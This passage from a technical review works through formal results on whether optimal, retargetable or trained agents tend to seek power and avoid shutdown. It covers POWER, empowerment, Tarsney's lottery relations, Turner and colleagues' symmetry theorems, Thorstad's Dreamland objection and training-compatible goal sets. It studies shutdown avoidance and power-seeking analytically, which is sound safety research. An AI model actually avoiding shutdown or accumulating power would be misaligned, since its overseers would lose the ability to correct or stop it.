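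Turner and colleagues compare this to the difference between a mean and a median. For the third of reward functions that rank w highest, choosing WAIT gains 1/4 per step on average, the expected gap between the largest and second-largest of three draws. A third of 1/4 is 1/12, exactly the difference between 3/4 and 2/3. For the other two thirds, WAIT costs a one-step delay, which hardly affects the mean but still makes GO strictly better. POWER averages the sizes of these gains and losses, while optimality probability counts how many reward functions favour each action. (Under the average-reward criterion the delay costs nothing, so WAIT is average-optimal for every reward function.)

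On the podcast AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport anywhere on Earth except one place, and who could spend an extra step upgrading the teleporter to reach that place too. The upgrade adds a little power, but for most destinations the best plan is to go there immediately.

### Empowerment counts influence without goals

An older measure, *empowerment*, leaves goals out. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, describe it as a task-independent stand-in for being prepared, something like the value of owning a corkscrew when you have no bottle to open. They define it as the *channel capacity* from an agent's actions to what its sensors register later. For a sequence $A$ of $n$ actions and the resulting sensor reading $S$,

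$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(A)} I(A;S)$$

The *mutual information* $I(A;S)$ is the average number of bits the reading provides about the agent's actions. The maximum is over all probability distributions over actions. If a coin flip sent the agent from s0 to off or h regardless of its action, its one-step empowerment at s0 would be zero, even though both states are reachable.

When every action has a deterministic outcome, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. At a horizon of two steps, empowerment is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits at s0, 1 bit at the hub and 0 at off, which is the same ranking as under POWER with uniform rewards. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to the agent's death.

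Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary horizon. In one of their examples, its value differs between even and odd horizons, so it never converges. Empowerment also ignores rewards along the way. They describe two environments with the same empowerment at every horizon, although only one lets the agent choose its intermediate and final states independently and so collect the best reward at each stage. They suggest that a version based on whole trajectories might fix this.

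Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, adopt a version of that kind and find another problem. In their example, a robot decides which of two interfaces a person can use for three steps. One is a board of seven switches that doesn't affect any of the person's four possible goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives eight choices per step and 9 bits over the three steps. The other interface lets the person achieve any of the four goals but allows only 13 trajectories (four goals reached at any of three times, or none reached), or about 3.7 bits. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment would choose the switchboard, leaving the person unable to achieve any of the goals.

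POWER can have the same problem. If every state has an independent uniform reward, a very patient person has POWER of 128/129 with the board's 128 configurations, compared with 5/6 with the four goals and the starting position. The useful interface has higher POWER only if the reward distribution reflects what people might want.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared empowerment with a measure based on the probability of attaining each goal, in 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. Every outcome was a possible goal, so all influence over outcomes was relevant. Even so, the rank correlation between the two measures averaged only 0.58, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

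### Ranking options without choosing a distribution

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) instead considers only what follows from near-total ignorance of an agent's goals, using finite decision trees in place of MDPs. The agent maximises expected utility and cares only about final outcomes, of which there are at least three. A position in the tree gives it access to a set of lotteries over those outcomes, one for each strategy. Roughly, more power means a larger set.

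Tarsney assumes three things about the distribution of utility functions. Swapping utilities between outcomes doesn't change how likely a utility function is, no region of possible utility functions has probability zero, and the agent almost surely isn't indifferent between all outcomes. A *random agent* has a utility function drawn from such a distribution and breaks ties at random. The table gives four ways in which a set of lotteries $X$ can be larger than a set $Y$, and what each implies about a random agent's choice.

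| Relation | Chance of choosing $X$ over $Y$ |
|---|---|
| $X$ contains all of $Y$ and more | Above 1/2 |
| $Y$ lies in the interior of $X$, away from its boundary | 1 |
| $X$ contains all of $Y$ and more, after relabelling the outcomes in $Y$ | At least 1/2 |
| $Y$ lies in the interior of $X$, after relabelling the outcomes in $Y$ | Above 1/2 |

The second result is the strongest because, whichever lottery in $Y$ is best, $X$ contains one that shifts a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Survival often satisfies the first relation, if a living agent could do nothing and produce the same lottery as if it had died. The five-state example satisfies only the third relation, because the agent can't reach off from the hub. That relation guarantees only that ON is at least as likely as OFF, but with independent uniform utilities on off, A and B, the chance of ON is 2/3.

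Many pairs of options satisfy none of the four relations, and Tarsney proves that no cleverer definition can fill all the gaps. Take four outcomes and two options:

- **Eliminate:** the agent rules out one outcome and gets each of the others with probability 1/3.
- **Boost:** the agent raises one outcome to probability 1/2 and gets each of the others with probability 1/6.

If three outcomes have utility 1 and the fourth has utility 0, eliminating yields 1 and boosting yields 5/6. If only one outcome has utility 1 and the rest have 0, eliminating yields 1/3 and boosting yields 1/2. An agent satisfied by most outcomes therefore does better by avoiding the worst one, while an agent satisfied only by the best outcome does better by making it more likely. Distributions that meet all three assumptions can come arbitrarily close to either case. Whichever option a ranking places higher, some permitted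 distribution makes a random agent almost certain to choose the other, so no convergent instrumental goal can rank all options.

POWER ranks every pair of states, but only once a distribution is specified. With independent uniform utilities, both options here happen to have an average optimal value of exactly 0.6. Shifting the distribution towards agents that are easy to please would favour one option, while shifting it towards agents that are hard to please would favour the other.

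The gaps matter less if one option offers *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery, so no other position is better under any utility function. Tarsney argues that near-absolute power is almost as attractive, because expected utility changes continuously with the set of available lotteries.

An agent might have to gamble to gain near-absolute power. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. An agent that expects 0.5 if it doesn't try should try only if its chance of success is above 50%, and one that expects 0.95 needs a chance above 95%. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power than about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and rules out other things they might want. It is not yet known how likely a random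 agent is to take such a gamble, which depends on how bad failure would be and on the distribution of utilities.

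## The symmetry proof that most reward functions favour keeping options open

POWER and optimality probability both depend on how likely each goal is, and nobody knows which goals future agents are likely to have. Turner and colleagues avoid choosing a distribution by comparing each reward function only with its own rearrangements, which shuffle the same rewards among the states. They then count how many rearrangements favour each option. If at least as many rearrangements favour one option as any other, whatever rewards we start with, then most reward functions favour that option in this sense.

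### Permutations, copies and orbits

A *permutation* $\phi$ of the states sends each state to a state, and never sends two states to the same one. Applying it to a reward vector $\mathbf{r}$ gives a new reward vector $\phi\cdot\mathbf{r}$, in which the state $\phi(s)$ has the reward that $s$ had in $\mathbf{r}$. A permutation moves the entries of a visit distribution in the same way. An *involution* is a permutation that swaps some pairs of states and leaves the others alone, so applying it twice changes nothing. The first example used an involution when it swapped the rewards of off and A, which made shutdown optimal at every discount rate above zero.

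A set of visit distributions $L$ *contains a copy* of another set $S$ if some involution turns every member of $S$ into a member of $L$. Roughly, $L$ gives the agent every option that $S$ does, once we relabel some states.

The *orbit* of a reward function is the set of all its rearrangements. With five states and five different rewards, the orbit has 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 members. The rewards 5, 6, 0, 0 and 0 have only 20 arrangements, because exchanging zeros changes nothing. A constant reward function is the only member of its orbit.

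Now take two quantities, $f_1$ and $f_2$, that depend on the reward function, such as the values of two options. Turner and colleagues write $f_1 \ge_{\text{most}} f_2$ if every orbit satisfies

$$\big|\{\mathbf{r}' \text{ in the orbit}: f_1(\mathbf{r}') > f_2(\mathbf{r}')\}\big| \ \ge\ \big|\{\mathbf{r}' \text{ in the orbit}: f_1(\mathbf{r}') < f_2(\mathbf{r}')\}\big|$$

This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most". Ties count for neither side, and an even split satisfies the inequality. It guarantees only that $f_1$ is at least as large as $f_2$ for at least half of each orbit. Two such comparisons also don't establish a ranking that most reward functions share. Most might favour going right over going left, and most might favour going left over shutdown, but the rearrangements that satisfy one comparison need not satisfy the other.

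Turner and colleagues state their results for probability distributions over reward functions. The orbit of a distribution is the set of distributions produced by permuting the states. A single known reward function is the special case in which one function has all the probability. If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, permuting the states leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged. The orbit then has only one member, so the inequality $f_1 \ge f_2$ must hold for that distribution itself.

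The count weights all members of an orbit equally, which matches Tarsney's assumption about swapped utilities. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some members may be more likely than others in practice.

### Why the smaller set cannot win the count

Suppose that $L$ contains a copy of $S$ via the involution $\phi$. Let $V_S(\mathbf{r})$ be the highest value of $\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{r}$ for any $\mathbf{f}$ in $S$, and define $V_L(\mathbf{r})$ in the same way. If a reward function strictly favours $S$, so that $V_S(\mathbf{r}) > V_L(\mathbf{r})$, then

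$$V_S(\phi\cdot\mathbf{r}) = V_{\phi\cdot S}(\mathbf{r}) \le V_L(\mathbf{r}) < V_S(\mathbf{r}) = V_{\phi\cdot S}(\phi\cdot\mathbf{r}) \le V_L(\phi\cdot\mathbf{r})$$

The two equalities hold because rearranging both vectors in the same way doesn't change their dot product. The left one also uses that applying $\phi$ twice to $\mathbf{r}$ gives $\mathbf{r}$ back. The two weak inequalities hold because every member of $\phi\cdot S$ is in $L$, and a set's maximum is at least as high as that of any subset. The strict inequality in the middle is the assumption. Together, the two ends of the chain show that the rearranged reward function strictly favours $L$.

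So $\phi$ maps every reward function that favours $S$ to one in the same orbit that favours $L$. No two map to the same one, because applying $\phi$ again recovers the original. Therefore, at least as many members of the orbit favour $L$ as favour $S$.

(The argument needs an involution. Suppose the agent can stay in state a or state b, and a third state c is out of reach, with rewards of 2, 1 and 3. Moving a's reward to b, b's to c and c's to a leaves a with 3 and b with 2, so the agent still prefers a. Simply swapping a and b reverses the preference.)

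In the five-state example, the agent's options under average reward are to stay forever in off, A or B. The smaller set contains off, and the larger one contains A and B. If the five rewards are all different, there are 20 ways to give two of them to s0 and h, where they don't affect average reward. The other three can go to off, A and B in six orders, and off gets the largest in two of them. OFF is therefore average-optimal in 20 × 2 = 40 of the 120 arrangements, and ON in the other 80.

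If ON gives access to $n$ absorbing states instead of two, each of the $n+1$ relevant states has the largest reward equally often across the orbit, so OFF is average-optimal for $1/(n+1)$ of the reward functions in the orbit. For $n = 99$, this fraction is 1%.

When some rewards are equal, ON and OFF can tie, but ON still has the higher average reward in more arrangements than OFF does. The goal from the first example, with rewards of 5, 6 and three zeros, has 20 arrangements. ON has the higher average reward in 12 and OFF in 6. They tie in the remaining 2, where the two positive rewards are at s0 and h.

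### Three results and their conditions

So far we have compared only two sets. An optimal action must do at least as well as every other option, so a swap that makes $L$ better than $S$ must not also make some third option better than $L$. Much of the technical detail in Turner and colleagues' results serves to rule this out.

Their Proposition 6.9 compares two actions in the same state, at every discount rate. It applies if the visit distributions available after action $a$ contain a copy of those available after action $a'$. Then:

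- Under most reward distributions, $a$ seeks at least as much POWER as $a'$, provided that the agent can't return to the current state after taking $a'$.
- Under most reward distributions, $a$ is at least as likely to be optimal as $a'$, provided that the agent has no other way to get from the current state to the states that lie beyond $a$ and $a'$. (Actions with identical transition probabilities count as the same way.)

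Turner and colleagues illustrate the proof with an agent that can go left into one room, go right into another, or shut down. Each room has an entrance, which the agent only passes through, and two further states. The agent can stay in either of these in the right-hand room, but in only one of them in the left-hand room. Swapping each state on the left with its counterpart on the right turns every path through the left-hand room into a possible path through the right-hand room, which also has an extra path. So at every discount rate, going right is optimal for most reward functions when compared with going left. By similar reasoning, they suggest that a robot in a room with a vase will tend not to break it immediately, because breaking it only removes options.

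Theorem 6.13 compares where agents end up under average reward, rather than which action they take. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two sets of recurrent state distributions, which give the long-run share of time a policy spends in each state. Suppose that $D$ contains a copy of $D'$, and that the states where the agent spends time under $D$ and $D'$ don't overlap with those of any other non-dominated distribution. The second condition ensures that swapping rewards between $D$ and $D'$ leaves the rewards of the other distributions unchanged. Then average-optimal policies end up in $D$ for at least as many members of each orbit as they end up in $D'$.

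Corollary 6.14 is the simplest of the three to apply. Here $D'$ is one state in which the agent can stay forever, and $D$ is all its other long-run options. Together they cover every long-run option, so the separation condition holds automatically. The only remaining requirement is another state that the agent can reach with certainty and stay in. Average-optimal policies then tend to end up somewhere other than the chosen state. If there is a third such state, the reverse claim is false, meaning that some orbits strictly favour the alternatives.

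The corollary applies to A in the five-state example just as it does to shutdown, since most reward functions lead the agent to end up at off or B. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Average-optimal robots tend not to stay on that spot forever, but they may well pass through it. Shutdown differs because the agent can never leave it, so a policy that doesn't end up there must avoid entering it at all.

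The preference for ON can reverse when the agent's moves sometimes fail. Suppose that an agent heading for A or B gets there nine times in ten, and otherwise lands in the other one and stays there. Take a reward function that gives 10 in four states and 0 in the fifth, so its orbit has five members. If the 0 is at off, ON is better. If it is at A or B, ON averages only 9 per step, so OFF is better. If it is at s0 or h, the two tie. OFF is therefore better for two members of the orbit and ON for one. If the agent always reached the state it headed for, ON would be better for one and OFF for none. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that irregular randomness makes the copy condition hard to meet, and they leave "almost similar" sets of options to future work.

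### Why the shutdown result needs average reward

Proposition 6.9 holds at every discount rate, but it doesn't apply to ON and OFF because the copy condition fails. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the visit distribution for OFF (in the order s0, off, h, A, B) is (1, 9, 0, 0, 0), while those for ON are (1, 0, 0.9, 8.1, 0) and (1, 0, 0.9, 0, 8.1). A permutation can only reorder these numbers. OFF's distribution contains a 9, and neither of ON's does, because the agent spends one step at the hub before it settles. The condition fails at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, since OFF's distribution has two positive entries and each of ON's has three.

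The mismatch disappears under average reward, because the time spent passing through s0 and the hub no longer affects the result. Swapping A and off then meets the theorem's requirement.

Either of two small changes to the environment would make the copy condition hold at lower discount rates. If the agent could stay at the hub, ON would include the distribution (1, 0, 9, 0, 0), which is a copy of OFF's. If shutdown also took an extra step, OFF's distribution would contain 1, 0.9 and 8.1, like ON's.

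Without such a change, the conclusion itself can be false. Take the rewards 27, 26, 24, 18 and 0, with $\gamma = 1/2$. OFF is then optimal whenever the reward at off is higher than the average of two other rewards: the hub's, and the better of A's and B's. Going through all 120 arrangements, OFF is optimal in 70 and ON in 50. Four of the five rewards lie close together and well above the fifth, so averaging two of them often gives a lower number than picking one. A more patient agent puts less weight on the hub, and the result reverses:

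| Discount rate | Arrangements favouring OFF | Arrangements favouring ON |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma = 0.5$ | 70 | 50 |
| $\gamma = 0.9$ | 46 | 74 |
| Average reward | 40 | 80 |

POWER leaves out the hub's own reward, so the hub has more POWER than off in 80 of the 120 arrangements at every discount rate. At $\gamma = 1/2$, ON is therefore the POWER-seeking action for most of these reward functions, even though shutting down is optimal for most of them.

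The claim that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown comes from Corollary 6.14, which assumes average reward. Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries behind their all-discount results as "hard-to-satisfy", but say the average-reward results apply to many environments common in reinforcement learning. Such environments often contain several similar regions. For example, if a robot can move reliably between three similar rooms, its long-run options divide into three matching sets, one per room.

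Turner and colleagues' main illustration is the video game Pac-Man, in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. They keep the rules of movement but drop the usual score, so a reward function can assign any number to any state. In the position they consider, going left takes the player into a ghost and then a "game over" state that the player can't leave. The other directions give access to thousands of long-run options. By Corollary 6.14, average-optimal policies tend not to go left.

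The result applies only to dying immediately. In this model, the game-over screen shows the final configuration of the maze, so dying later in a different position leads to a different absorbing state with its own reward. Many of the options that count in favour of surviving the immediate threat are therefore other ways for the game to end.

### From half of each orbit to three quarters

The relation $\ge_{\text{most}}$ guarantees only half of each orbit, however many options the larger set contains. Turner and colleagues asked whether an environment with a million suitable involutions guarantees a stronger tendency than an environment with one, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove that it can in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

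By definition, $L$ contains $n$ copies of $S$ if there are $n$ involutions, each of which swaps $S$ with a part of $L$ and leaves the parts used by the other involutions in place. Each reward function that favours $S$ then has $n$ partners that favour $L$, and no two reward functions share a partner. At least $n$ times as many members of the orbit therefore favour $L$ as favour $S$, so $L$ is at least as good as $S$ for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the orbit.

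In the five-state example, $n$ is 2. When an arrangement puts the largest of the three relevant rewards at off, one involution moves that reward to A and the other moves it to B, so the two resulting arrangements must differ. The 40 arrangements that favour OFF therefore have 80 partners, and together these make up the whole orbit.

The two-room environment has four states in which the agent can stay: shutdown, one state on the left and two on the right. The earlier result is that avoiding shutdown is average-optimal for at least half of every orbit, and Turner and Tadepalli raise this bound to three quarters. They suggest that in Pac-Man, which has far more alternatives, perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death average-optimal.

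Their bound counts only whole copies of the set of shutdown states. If two states represent shutdown and three represent the alternatives, the alternatives contain only one copy, so the theorem guarantees them a share of only one half. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that the alternatives should win by a ratio of at least 3 to 2. In a simple case with average reward and a different reward for each of the five states, a direct count gives exactly this ratio, because each state has the highest reward equally often. With $m$ shutdown states and $n$ alternatives, the same count gives shares of $m/(m+n)$ and $n/(m+n)$.

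### Dreamland

The same formula favours shutdown if $m$ is larger than $n$. Thorstad (2026) builds an objection on this in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any state in Dreamland to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

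In the five-state example, two states lie behind ON. If the agent can stay in any of the $m$ states of Dreamland, OFF is average-optimal in the following share of each orbit with distinct rewards:

| States in Dreamland ($m$) | Share favouring OFF |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 8 | 4/5 |
| 98 | 98/100 |

Dreamland also satisfies the copy condition at every discount rate, which ordinary shutdown does not. Suppose the agent enters Dreamland at one state and can move from there to at least two others. Swapping the hub with the entrance, and A and B with two of the other states, turns every course through ON into a course through Dreamland. (Thorstad also presents ordinary shutdown as a consequence of the all-discount result, with a footnote directing readers to Corollary 6.14 for the full inference.)

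Thorstad considers two replies that defenders of the theorem could give, and argues that each has a problem. They could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland and stay there. The danger would then be easy to remove, since designers could tell their agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states of Dreamland are all much alike, and would value them much as it values a single shutdown state. Thorstad has sympathy for this second reply but thinks it gives up the counting argument. If splitting shutdown into many states wouldn't change what agents do, then a model's use of one state for shutdown is little evidence of how likely they are to avoid it.

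The second reply still allows some kind of count, but not of states alone, because we must first establish which states the agent could value differently. Suppose every goal the agent might have gives all Dreamland states the same reward. Most rearrangements in the original orbit then represent goals the agent could never have. If we permute rewards only among A, B and Dreamland as a whole, OFF's share returns to 1/3. But if every possible goal also gives A and B the same reward, there are only two outcomes, and OFF and ON each win half the time.

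### What counts as a separate state

In a related dispute on an internet forum, a commenter named Ofer objected that without a well-chosen reward distribution, POWER depends on arbitrary choices in the model's design. Turner quotes Ofer in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, a post responding to critics.

Such a choice is easy to construct. In the five-state example, a modeller could give every state two available actions and add a record of the agent's first three actions to the state. If recording continues after shutdown, OFF leads to four final states, which differ only in the record. ON also leads to four, two at A and two at B. The final states are now split evenly between OFF and ON, although nothing about the original environment has changed. If recording stops at shutdown, OFF leads to one final state and ON still leads to four, so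 OFF's share falls to 1/5. The modeller could defend this second version by arguing that an agent that has shut down no longer takes any actions to record.

Turner answers that the modeller doesn't get to choose the MDP. An agent's architecture includes a way of encoding states and actions, and these encodings, together with how the environment behaves, determine the MDP. In *MDPs are not subjective*, Turner considers the suggestion that five googolplex states might represent death at the hands of Pac-Man's red ghost, so that reward functions could distinguish between five googolplex versions of the same game-over screen. (A googolplex is 1 followed by $10^{100}$ zeros.) This is a factual claim about the agent's encoding, and it is false. Turner agrees that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately, because dying would offer so many choices. But being uncertain about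 an agent's encoding doesn't justify assuming any encoding one likes.

This answers the charge of arbitrariness well when we know the agent's architecture. On this answer, the arithmetic behind Dreamland still holds, since an encoding with enough distinct shutdown states would reverse the usual conclusion. We can't use the theorems to predict how the count will turn out for a future agent whose encoding nobody has specified. Designers choose the architecture, so they could in principle give an agent many distinguishable ways of being shut down. That would change which option most reward functions in an orbit favour, but it would make a trained agent more willing to shut down only if training picked goals from the orbit fairly evenly.

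## From optimal policies to retargetable and trained agents

The agents considered so far have all been optimal for some reward function, but Turner and Tadepalli show that the symmetry proofs require only a weaker property called *retargetability*. Roughly, an agent is retargetable if changing its goal can redirect its choice from a smaller set of outcomes to a larger one. The weaker requirement matters because training rarely produces an optimal agent, so proofs that required optimality might not apply to anything people will build.

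Suppose a decision rule takes a parameter $\theta$, such as a reward function, and ends up in a set of outcomes $X$ with probability $p(X \mid \theta)$. The rule is retargetable from $S$ to $L$ if a single permutation $\phi$ reverses every preference for $S$:

$$p(S \mid \theta) > p(L \mid \theta) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(S \mid \phi\cdot\theta) < p(L \mid \phi\cdot\theta)$$

A rule is retargetable $n$ times over if every orbit has $n$ permutations that meet three conditions:

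- Each permutation turns every parameter that favours $S$ into one that favours $L$.
- The permuted parameters are still in the set under consideration.
- Two different permutations never produce the same parameter, even from different starting points.

By the same counting as for $n$ copies, at least $n$ times as many members of each orbit then favour $L$ as favour $S$.

The parameter need not be a reward function. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a rule that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks $S$ if the number is 1 and $L$ otherwise. Swapping 1 with each of the other numbers gives five permutations, matching the five cases out of six in which the rule picks $L$.

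### Why optimality drops out

The earlier proof compared the highest values available in $S$ and $L$. Replacing those values with probabilities of choice gives almost the same chain. Let $\mathbf{u}$ be a vector of utilities for which the rule favours $S$, and let $\phi$ be an involution that turns $S$ into part of $L$. Then

$$p(S \mid \phi\cdot\mathbf{u}) = p(\phi\cdot S \mid \mathbf{u}) \le p(L \mid \mathbf{u}) < p(S \mid \mathbf{u}) = p(\phi\cdot S \mid \phi\cdot\mathbf{u}) \le p(L \mid \phi\cdot\mathbf{u})$$

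The equalities hold if the rule depends only on the expected utilities of the options and the relabelling leaves the full menu of options unchanged. Relabelling the options and the utilities together then does not change the choice probabilities. The weak inequalities hold because choosing something from a set is at least as probable as choosing something from part of it.

This argument doesn't require the rule to prefer higher utility. An agent that minimises utility has the same tendency, since minimising $\mathbf{u}$ is the same as maximising $-\mathbf{u}$. Turner and Tadepalli also cover agents that take the best of a few randomly drawn options, and *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the top fraction of their options.

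### A noisy chooser and a satisficer

The three final outcomes in the five-state example (off, A and B) can be assigned utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in six different orders, and off has each utility in two of them.

A *Boltzmann-rational* chooser picks each option with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the option's expected utility and the temperature $T$ sets how noisy the choice is. A *satisficer* picks at random among the options whose expected utility reaches a threshold, here 3. The table gives the probability that each chooser ends up at off.

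| Utility at off | Boltzmann, $T=1$ | Boltzmann, $T=20$ | Satisficer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.419 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.326 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.254 | 0 |

At $T=1$, shutdown is more probable than the alternatives combined in two of the six arrangements, just as for an optimal agent. At $T=20$ it never is. The satisficer favours the alternatives in two arrangements and is evenly split in the other four. (Turner and Tadepalli write that the larger set strictly wins in two thirds of the arrangements for the satisficer too, but their own figures show two wins and four ties. The theorem allows ties, so it is unaffected.)

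Each column averages 1/3, as it would under any rule that picks exactly one of the three outcomes and treats them alike. Noise therefore affects how much the choice depends on the utilities but not the average chance of shutdown.

A rule that picks a final outcome at random, regardless of the utilities, still counts as retargetable, because it never favours $S$ and so there is nothing to reverse. Turner and Tadepalli distinguish this from acting at random, comparing it to driving to a randomly chosen destination rather than turning the steering wheel randomly. An agent that flips a coin between OFF and ON shuts down half the time, whereas one that picks a final outcome at random shuts down a third of the time.

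Turner and Tadepalli's example of a rule that is not retargetable, which they call "stubborn", always picks $S$ whatever the parameter. An agent hard-wired to shut down would be stubborn. They expect useful general-purpose agents to be retargetable, since people will want to direct them to many tasks. But an agent could in principle be retargetable between A and B, and so useful for both, while remaining stubborn about shutdown.

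### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli use the theorem to ask whether agents tend to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player avoids traps and collects treasure. The game was notoriously hard for learning algorithms because its rewards are so rare.

Suppose a reward function can assign any number to any screen, only the screen at step 1,000 matters, and the agent brings about the best screen it can reach. The agent can reach many more final screens if it leaves, because other rooms, scores and inventories become available. If it can reach at least $n$ times as many, then in each orbit, at least $n$ times as many reward functions make it leave as make it stay. This model treats nearly identical screens as separate outcomes with unrelated rewards. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that a typical reward function of this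 kind would look like random noise to a person.

Their second model has only four numbers, which are the values of a key, a sword, a torch and an amulet in the final inventory. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing. An agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's value with each of the other three gives three permutations, so for positive values, leaving wins by at least 3 to 1. (This bound is loose. The agent can also leave and finish with both a key and a sword, which beats a key alone whenever the sword has positive value.)

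Both models assume that the game is deterministic, that the agent can bring about any reachable final screen, and that it breaks ties at random. Real learning algorithms may not meet these assumptions. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, doesn't explore well enough to leave the first room, whatever values the four items have, so it isn't retargetable away from that room. Go-Explore, published in 2021, explores much better and probably is retargetable away from it. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. They support this with informal reasoning about what the algorithms can reach, not with an experiment.

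The prediction also depends on whether rewards are assigned to outcomes or to actions. Suppose the player will die unless it immediately climbs down a ladder. If rewards are assigned to final outcomes, most reward functions favour climbing down. If they are assigned to the five possible first actions, climbing down has the highest reward in only a fifth of the arrangements, so most reward functions favour an action that leads to death. Turner and Tadepalli show that a simple learner with 100 rounds to try the actions has the same four-to-one tendency towards actions that lead to death. They consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, but also less useful in practice.

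### The goals that training leaves open

Retargetability arguments do not assume optimal behaviour, but their counts still cover every rearrangement of a reward function, including many that training rules out. Krakovna and Kramár (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that training does not rule out. They assume that a trained agent has a goal that a reward function can represent, which is disputed.

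"Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents" divides the states into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. The *training-compatible goal set* contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action in each visited state is optimal. We can't tell from the agent's behaviour in training which of these functions it has learned, because that behaviour is optimal for all of them.

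Krakovna and Kramár illustrate this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent earns its reward by reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level, so the goal set includes reward functions that reward reaching the coin and others that reward reaching the end. When experimenters moved the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation even though its training rewards were correct.

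Now put a trained agent in a state $s_{\text{new}}$ that it never visited in training. One action leads with certainty to a terminal state, which represents shutdown, and the other actions lead elsewhere. Krakovna and Kramár assume that the terminal state is also new, that the agent can't get from $s_{\text{new}}$ to any state it visited in training, and that no reward is negative. They then permute rewards among the unseen states only. This leaves the rewards received in training unchanged, so the new reward function is still in the goal set. (Strictly, the agent must also have been unable to reach the unseen states during training. Otherwise, moving a large reward to one of them could make a different action optimal in a training state.)

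A state is *recurrent* if some policy is certain to return to it. For a recurrent state that the agent can reach from $s_{\text{new}}$, let $V$ be the expected discounted number of visits, counting the first step after $s_{\text{new}}$ as undiscounted. $V$ grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The terminal state, by contrast, pays its reward only once. If shutdown is optimal, it must pay at least as much as going to the recurrent state and returning to it repeatedly:

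$$r(\text{term}) \ge V\, r(\text{rec})$$

If $V > 1$, then $r(\text{term}) > r(\text{rec})$, unless both are zero. If we swap the two rewards, the agent can collect $V\,r(\text{term})$ at the recurrent state but only $r(\text{rec})$ by shutting down, so shutdown is no longer optimal.

Each recurrent state with $V > 1$ provides one such swap. Different swaps move the terminal state's high reward to different states, so they always produce different reward functions. With $n$ such recurrent states, avoiding shutdown is therefore at least as good as shutting down for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the goals in each orbit. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, $n$ rises to the number of reachable recurrent states.

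In the five-state example, let s0 be the new state. The agent can arrive at A on its second step and stay there, so $V = \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. This exceeds 1 when $\gamma > 1/2$ and equals 9 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the reward is 5 at off, 0.5 at A and 0 elsewhere. The return is 5 from shutting down and 4.5 from going to A, so shutdown is optimal. If we swap the rewards at off and A, the return is 0.5 from shutting down and 45 from going to A. The same argument works for B, so $n = 2$ and the bound is two thirds.

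Turner and colleagues let an absorbing state give its reward at every step, and their shutdown result needed average reward. Here shutdown gives its reward only once, so the result can hold at discount rates well below 1, but it also depends on the sign of the rewards. With $\gamma = 0.9$, ON is optimal in all 120 arrangements of the rewards 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 across the five states. If the rewards are −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5, OFF is optimal in all 120, because an agent that stays on keeps incurring penalties. Krakovna and Kramár list non-negative rewards among the assumptions they would like future work to relax.

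### From a share of goals to a probability

To turn the share of goals into a probability, Krakovna and Kramár add the assumption that training picks the agent's goal uniformly at random from the training-compatible set. Thorstad, in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, identifies this as the assumption on which the argument depends. (If the set is infinite, the assumption needs a more careful statement. Thorstad suggests limiting the size of the rewards and rounding them, so that the set becomes finite.)

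The argument can still work when goals are not all equally likely. Suppose that a goal favouring shutdown is never more than $k$ times as likely as any of its $n$ swapped partners. Together, the partners are then at least $n/k$ times as likely as the original, so the probability that the agent's goal strictly favours shutdown is at most $k/(n+k)$. With $n = 99$ and $k = 10$, this bound is about 9%, compared with 1% if all goals are equally likely. With $n = 2$ and $k = 10$, it is 83%, which is too weak to be useful. A roughly even spread of probability is therefore enough only if the agent has many recurrent states to choose from.

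A strong enough bias in training reverses the conclusion. Suppose that exactly $1/(n+1)$ of the goals accept shutdown, but that training puts 90% of its weight on them and spreads the weight evenly within each group:

| Recurrent states ($n$) | Chance of shutdown if all goals are equally likely | Chance of shutdown with 90% weight on accepting goals | Likelihood of each accepting goal relative to each avoiding goal |
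|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 90% | 18 times |
| 9 | 10% | 90% | 81 times |
| 99 | 1% | 90% | 891 times |

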